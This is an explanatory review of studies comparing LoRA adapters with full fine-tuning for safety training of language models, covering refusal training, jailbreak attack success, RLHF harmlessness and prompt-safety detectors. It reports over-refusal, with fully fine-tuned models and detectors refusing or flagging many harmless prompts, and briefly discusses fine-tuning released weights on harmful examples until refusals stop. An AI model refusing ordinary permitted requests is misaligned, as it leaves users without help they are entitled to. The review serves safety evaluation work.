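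To explain the difference, Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how many directions the full update had changed. A matrix acts with a certain strength, called a singular value, in each of its independent directions. The stable rank is

(sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

The stable rank of an update is close to 1 if one direction dominates and 50 if 50 directions are equally strong. In most layers of the 14B model, the update from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Yet earlier research suggests that refusal depends largely on one direction, or a few, in a model's internal states. Full fine-tuning may therefore have changed dozens of directions that weren't needed for safety, and some of those may have mattered for reasoning.

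The tests of different LoRA settings fit this explanation. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Adapting only the up projection, one of three matrices in each MLP layer of these models, worked about as well as adapting all three. Adapting 16 middle layers of the 48 was nearly as good as adapting every layer, while adapting 16 early or late layers was noticeably worse.

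### How spare rank damages the base model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified case in which the model is a single matrix. The model starts with a perfect solution to a base task, which represents reasoning, and then learns a second task, which represents safety. The two tasks depend on separate directions in the input. The inputs for the safety task also contain a little noise along the reasoning directions, but the correct output does not depend on that noise.

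Because of that noise, training on the safety task favours a matrix that ignores the reasoning directions. Full fine-tuning therefore erases the base task completely if it runs until the loss stops falling. A LoRA of rank r can't change the matrix that much. It uses the rank it needs, k, to learn the safety task and the remaining r − k to delete the strongest reasoning directions.

Let D be the stable rank of the matrix that solves the base task. The strongest direction accounts for a share 1/D of that matrix's total squared strength, so deleting r − k directions removes at most (r − k)/D of it. This gives the paper's main result:

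loss on the base task ≤ C · (r − k)/D + a small term

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the task entirely. Suppose safety needs rank 1 and a developer chooses rank 4, which leaves 3 to spare. If D is 100, the base task loses at most about 3% of C. If D is 5, it could lose 60%.

If the rank is too low, the adapter can't fully learn the safety task. For a safety task with a stable rank of 4, a rank-1 LoRA leaves a safety loss of at least C · (1 − 1/4), or three-quarters of the maximum. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability being preserved is spread over many directions. In simulations, no rank worked for both tasks when D was 1.2, a narrow range worked when D was 15.5, and a wide range worked when D was 118.5.

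This helps explain how a small update could be safer than a large one, but it doesn't closely match a language model. Real fine-tuning stops long before it has erased everything it could, and the claim that reasoning has a high D is based on intuition rather than measurement.

The researchers looked for a case where LoRA should fail. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-following model without long reasoning, and measured how its scores changed on three tests of language understanding. LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and ability. They suggest this is because following instructions has a lower D than reasoning, but this was also by far the smallest model they tested, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

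### LoRA on ordinary chat models

Mou and colleagues found a clear advantage for LoRA on larger instruction-following models, so the failure on the 1.5B model does not generalize to all models. They compared the always-on safety LoRA described earlier with full fine-tuning on the same 4,000 jailbreak examples, and with full fine-tuning on those examples plus 12,000 general ones. Each cell lists attack success on WildJailbreak, the MT-Bench score for conversation, and MMLU accuracy, in that order.

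| Model | Full, safety data only | Full, safety and general data | LoRA, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.05% / 6.64 / 67.2% | 16.3% / 6.80 / 68.8% | 7.8% / 7.64 / 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05% / 6.06 / 9.3% | 15.3% / 7.10 / 63.4% | 0.5% / 7.31 / 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% / 3.08 / 6.3% | 29.4% / 5.83 / 55.5% | 7.2% / 6.20 / 53.4% |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped almost every attack but badly damaged two of the three models. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and scores of 6% and 9% mean the models mostly weren't answering. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models often refused harmless prompts. Adding general data to the training set repaired most of this damage but lost much of the safety gain.

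The results differ with DPO, where full fine-tuning reduced attack success more than LoRA did. On Qwen, full DPO on safety data cut attack success to 16.0%, compared with 29.4% for LoRA. It left the MT-Bench score unchanged but lowered the mathematics score by about five points. On Llama, attack success was 6.5% with full DPO and 11.2% with LoRA, but full DPO reduced the MMLU score to 11.8%. LoRA preserves ability partly by changing the model's behavior less, which can also mean the model learns less safety when the training signal is gentler.

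Mou and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over three rounds of new jailbreaks. On Llama, the attack success rate ended at 1.5% with LoRA and 8.7% with full fine-tuning. This difference is weak evidence about whether to store the safety changes in an adapter or in the model's own weights, because the LoRA was trained with supervised fine-tuning and the full model with DPO.

The two groups disagree on some details of why LoRA helps. Mou and colleagues measured how far each update overlapped with the main directions of the original weights, and found similarities mostly below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who used other measures, found only a slightly smaller overlap for LoRA in most layers. Mou and colleagues also found that very low ranks reduced ability slightly more than higher ranks, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Rank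 1 is therefore worth trying, but developers can't assume it will preserve ability best.

### How fair these comparisons are

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning needs a lower rate than LoRA, as the earlier work suggests, this rate may have made full fine-tuning more destructive than necessary. The different numbers of passes matter less, since the researchers tested the model after each pass.

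Some of the measured drop in reasoning also comes from refusals. The standard code for the two coding benchmarks starts each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence, partly because it pushed the fully fine-tuned model into writing code when it would otherwise often have refused. A model that refuses to write a harmless function gets the same score as one that has lost the ability to write it, but the two problems have different remedies. Adding harmless prompts to the training data can reduce refusals, and DirectRefusal contains none.

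The study does not test over-refusal separately, and it does not test jailbreaks, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave to other defences. Its safety result therefore covers only plain harmful requests. Mou and colleagues' results on disguised requests partly fill that gap, but for chat models rather than reasoning models. Together, the two papers give good evidence that LoRA does less damage than full fine-tuning when the training data consists only of refusals. They are weaker evidence against full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate and plenty of harmless examples.

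### One reward model, two ways to train

Both studies used written examples or preference pairs. For a developer with a safety reward model, the more direct question is whether reinforcement learning against that model works as well through LoRA as through full fine-tuning. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google with three sizes of PaLM 2 in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each task, they trained two policies against the same fixed reward model, one by updating all its weights and the other through LoRA.

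For harmlessness, the prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged whether each answer was harmless.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XXS | 66.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 70.3% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 75.5% | 96.6% | 96.4–98.2% |

The range in the last row covers ranks 1 to 16, with rank 1 scoring highest. LoRA used 80% as much peak memory as full training and trained 1.3 times as fast. On a separate helpfulness task, full training did slightly better, with a win rate of 63.0% compared with 57.9–61.3% for LoRA.

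This is the right experiment, but it did not test these policies for over-refusal or general ability. Scores this close to the ceiling also leave little room for a difference to appear. The results show that a LoRA can learn what a safety reward model rewards, but not whether its safety tax is lower than that of full training.

LoRA also worked for training the reward model. With LoRA ranks from 1 to 16, the harmlessness reward model ordered 75.0–79.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76.6% for full fine-tuning. Training with LoRA used 43% as much peak memory as full fine-tuning.

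There seems to be no newer comparison of this kind for safety. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) covers general preferences and reports that PPO with LoRA did slightly better than PPO with full training. Recent safety work often leaves out full fine-tuning. For example, *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with Granite Guardian 3.1 8B as the safety reward model, but uses LoRA in all its experiments.

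### Classifying prompts

The most careful comparison concerns detection. Alderete and colleagues, at the monitoring company Fiddler AI, trained detectors from an encoder, which reads a prompt in both directions at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right as chat models do. Each model had 400 million parameters, and both had the same pretraining data and number of layers. Full fine-tuning changed 396 million parameters and LoRA about 8 million. The researchers repeated most versions 15 times with different random seeds. Before starting, they decided to call the methods equivalent if the results were within two percentage points of each other.

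The training data was AEGIS2.0, and an audit of its public files turned up several problems:

- In 990 rows, a placeholder stood in for the prompt.
- Of the 1,964 test rows, 219 shared a prompt with the training set, and 34 of those had a different label there.
- A second training file of 5,000 rows repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts that were already in the first one. This raised the unsafe share of the training data to 59%, compared with 53% in the cleaned test set.

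The researchers dropped the placeholder rows and removed the overlapping prompts from the test set, which left 29,095 training rows and 1,709 test rows. They kept the repeated unsafe prompts and acknowledge that these may have made the detectors flag too often.

They also trained the detector to give its verdict in three ways: through a new classification head, as a single written word, or as a written verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The table gives results at learning rates chosen in advance from earlier work, with LoRA first and full fine-tuning second. The first two columns show balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts passed. The last row shows Ministral 3 8B, a general chat model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict.

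| Detector | AEGIS2.0 | WildJailbreak | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | Harmful OR-Bench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new head | 82.6% / 84.6% | 63.8% / 69.6% | 37.9% / 27.1% | 89.0% / 92.7% |
| Decoder, new head | 78.0% / 80.8% | 54.5% / 56.5% | 61.7% / 53.3% | 78.4% / 72.4% |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7% / 81.3% | 55.7% / 57.7% | 66.0% / 45.7% | 81.8% / 73.9% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7% / 82.6% | 69.0% / 68.7% | 29.1% / 34.2% | 88.4% / 93.0% |
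| Prompted 8B model | 76.8% | 77.7% | 2.6% | 94.7% |

On AEGIS2.0, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three points whenever the detector learned from the label alone. Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of the preset rate, but LoRA improved much more, from 83.6% to 86.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% to 86.8% for full fine-tuning.

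They then repeated the main test at the better rates, again with 15 runs per method. LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which counts as equivalent under the margin fixed in advance. The original gap on the encoder was mostly due to tuning. LoRA's greater sensitivity to the rate is still a disadvantage for a developer who can do only one run. At five times the preset rate, LoRA fell to 68.0% on the validation data, while full fine-tuning fell only to 83.2%.

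The matched search did not cover the decoder. Halving LoRA's learning rate for the one-word verdict raised its accuracy to 80.4% and cut the gap with full fine-tuning from 2.7 points to about 0.9, but full fine-tuning stayed at its preset learning rate.

### Writing a reason after the verdict

Training the decoder to add a reason for its verdict raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and closed the gap with full fine-tuning, which gained only 1.3. Ministral 3 8B wrote the reasons for the training data after seeing each prompt and its human label. The detector gives its verdict first, so the reason can't influence the verdict at test time, and an application that doesn't need the reason can stop generation after one word.

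Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA with substitutes for the real reasons to find out where the gain came from. A fixed sentence of about the same length gave 78.2%, slightly worse than no reason. Reasons taken from random other prompts gave 80.3%, reasons from other prompts with the same label gave 81.1%, and the prompt's own reason gave 82.7%. The gain therefore doesn't come from length alone, and part of it depends on the reason fitting the prompt.

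The gain from adding reasons may be smaller than four points. Halving the verdict-only LoRA's learning rate shrinks the gain to 2.3 points, and the researchers didn't retune the version with reasons. The effect on false alarms looks larger. Adding reasons cut the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the LoRA detector flagged from 66.0% to 29.1%, and the detector also caught more of the harmful prompts.

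### When the prompts look different

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning matters less than the differences between the trained detectors and the prompted 8B model, shown in the last three columns of the table. Every trained detector beat the 8B model's one-word verdict on AEGIS2.0 but did worse than the 8B model on WildJailbreak. The trained detectors also flagged 27–66% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-looking prompts, compared with 2–3% for the 8B model across its different formats.

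Moving the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the small detectors were worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the researchers set the thresholds of the detectors with a new head to catch as many harmful OR-Bench prompts as the 8B model did, those detectors flagged 30–87% of the harmless ones. Typing the prompt in capitals also lowered the trained detectors' scores on AEGIS2.0 by 8 to 23 points.

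The comparison is uneven because the 8B model is about 20 times as large as the 400M models, comes from a different family and may have been trained on the test prompts. Among the trained models, full fine-tuning usually flagged fewer harmless prompts than LoRA, but false-alarm rates varied widely between runs and LoRA was used at its less suitable learning rate. Detectors built on the internal states of a larger chat model may also generalise better than the 400M models.

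A developer could use both kinds, with a small detector screening every prompt and the 8B model checking only those the detector flags. A prompt would then count as harmful only when both agree. With the fully trained encoder, this would wrongly flag at most 2.6% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and catch between 87% and 93% of the harmful ones. The 8B model would rarely run if most traffic looks ordinary, but it can't catch harmful prompts that the detector misses.

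### What each method costs

The table compares the usual forms of each method. An adapter merged into the weights behaves like full fine-tuning in every row except the first.

| | Adapter | Full safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training memory | Half as many GPUs as full fine-tuning in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's supervised runs; 80% of the peak memory in Sidahmed and colleagues' reinforcement learning for harmlessness | 414 GB across eight chips for a 32B model in Huang and colleagues' runs |
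| Added inference cost | None for a merged LoRA; under 1% more computation for a side network; up to a second full pass for an ordinary LoRA detector | None for a model that generates answers; a separate guard model needs its own memory and pass |
| Speed of policy changes | Train and test a small file, then swap it; one base model can serve several | Train, test and deploy a new copy of all the weights |
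| Removability | Easy to switch off, replace or delete | Nothing to detach, though further training can undo it |

LoRA saves training memory because optimisers store extra numbers for every parameter they update, and LoRA updates far fewer. It saves a smaller share in reinforcement learning, which also keeps a reward model and a frozen reference policy in memory. The researchers used two GPUs for LoRA and four for full fine-tuning on the 7B and 8B models, and four and eight on the 14B model. They may not have used the fewest possible, so these counts give only a rough idea of the minimum.

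Training time is rarely the deciding factor between an adapter and full fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model on DirectRefusal in ten minutes on eight H200 chips. Testing the result, storing it and moving users to it takes much longer, and an adapter's small file helps most with these steps. It helps less when a detector's harm categories change, because both methods then need new labels.

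### Choosing for four situations

A small detection adapter such as LoRA-Guard suits a phone assistant because it would take up about 6 megabytes on a 1B model. The phone's memory is no reason to prefer LoRA for making the assistant's own answers safer, because training happens elsewhere and a merged LoRA takes up no more space than a full update. LoRA also did poorly on a 1.5B model, which is close in size to the models that run on phones. The manufacturer should try both methods for the answers and apply the better one to the weights before training the detector, since changing the weights changes the states that the detector takes as input.

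Suppose a company serves ten clients, each with its own safety policy, from one 8B model. Ten fully fine-tuned copies would take almost ten times as much space as one shared model with ten small adapters. Adapters suit this case better, and they let the company update one client's rules without retesting the other nine. The minimum standards for every client still belong in the shared weights, because a request that reaches the model without its adapter would otherwise get no protection.

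Full fine-tuning is a reasonable default for a developer training a new model, because the developer already has the hardware and the method adds no computation at inference. Huang and colleagues measured a safety tax when safety training was a separate stage after reasoning training. A developer who controls the whole process can instead mix safety rewards with reasoning and helpfulness tasks, though neither Huang and colleagues nor Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this. LoRA is useful for trial runs that need little compute, such as comparing two safety reward models before a large run, as long as the developer searches for a new learning rate when switching to full training. After release, the developer can also use a small adapter to ship an urgent fix while the next version is in training.

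An open-weight release rules out a separate adapter, so the developer has to choose between a merged LoRA and a full update. None of these comparisons measured which one better withstands further training on harmful examples. A rank-1 change might be easier to reverse than one spread over dozens of directions. The developer can compare the two before release by fine-tuning both versions on the same small set of harmful examples and seeing which stops refusing first.
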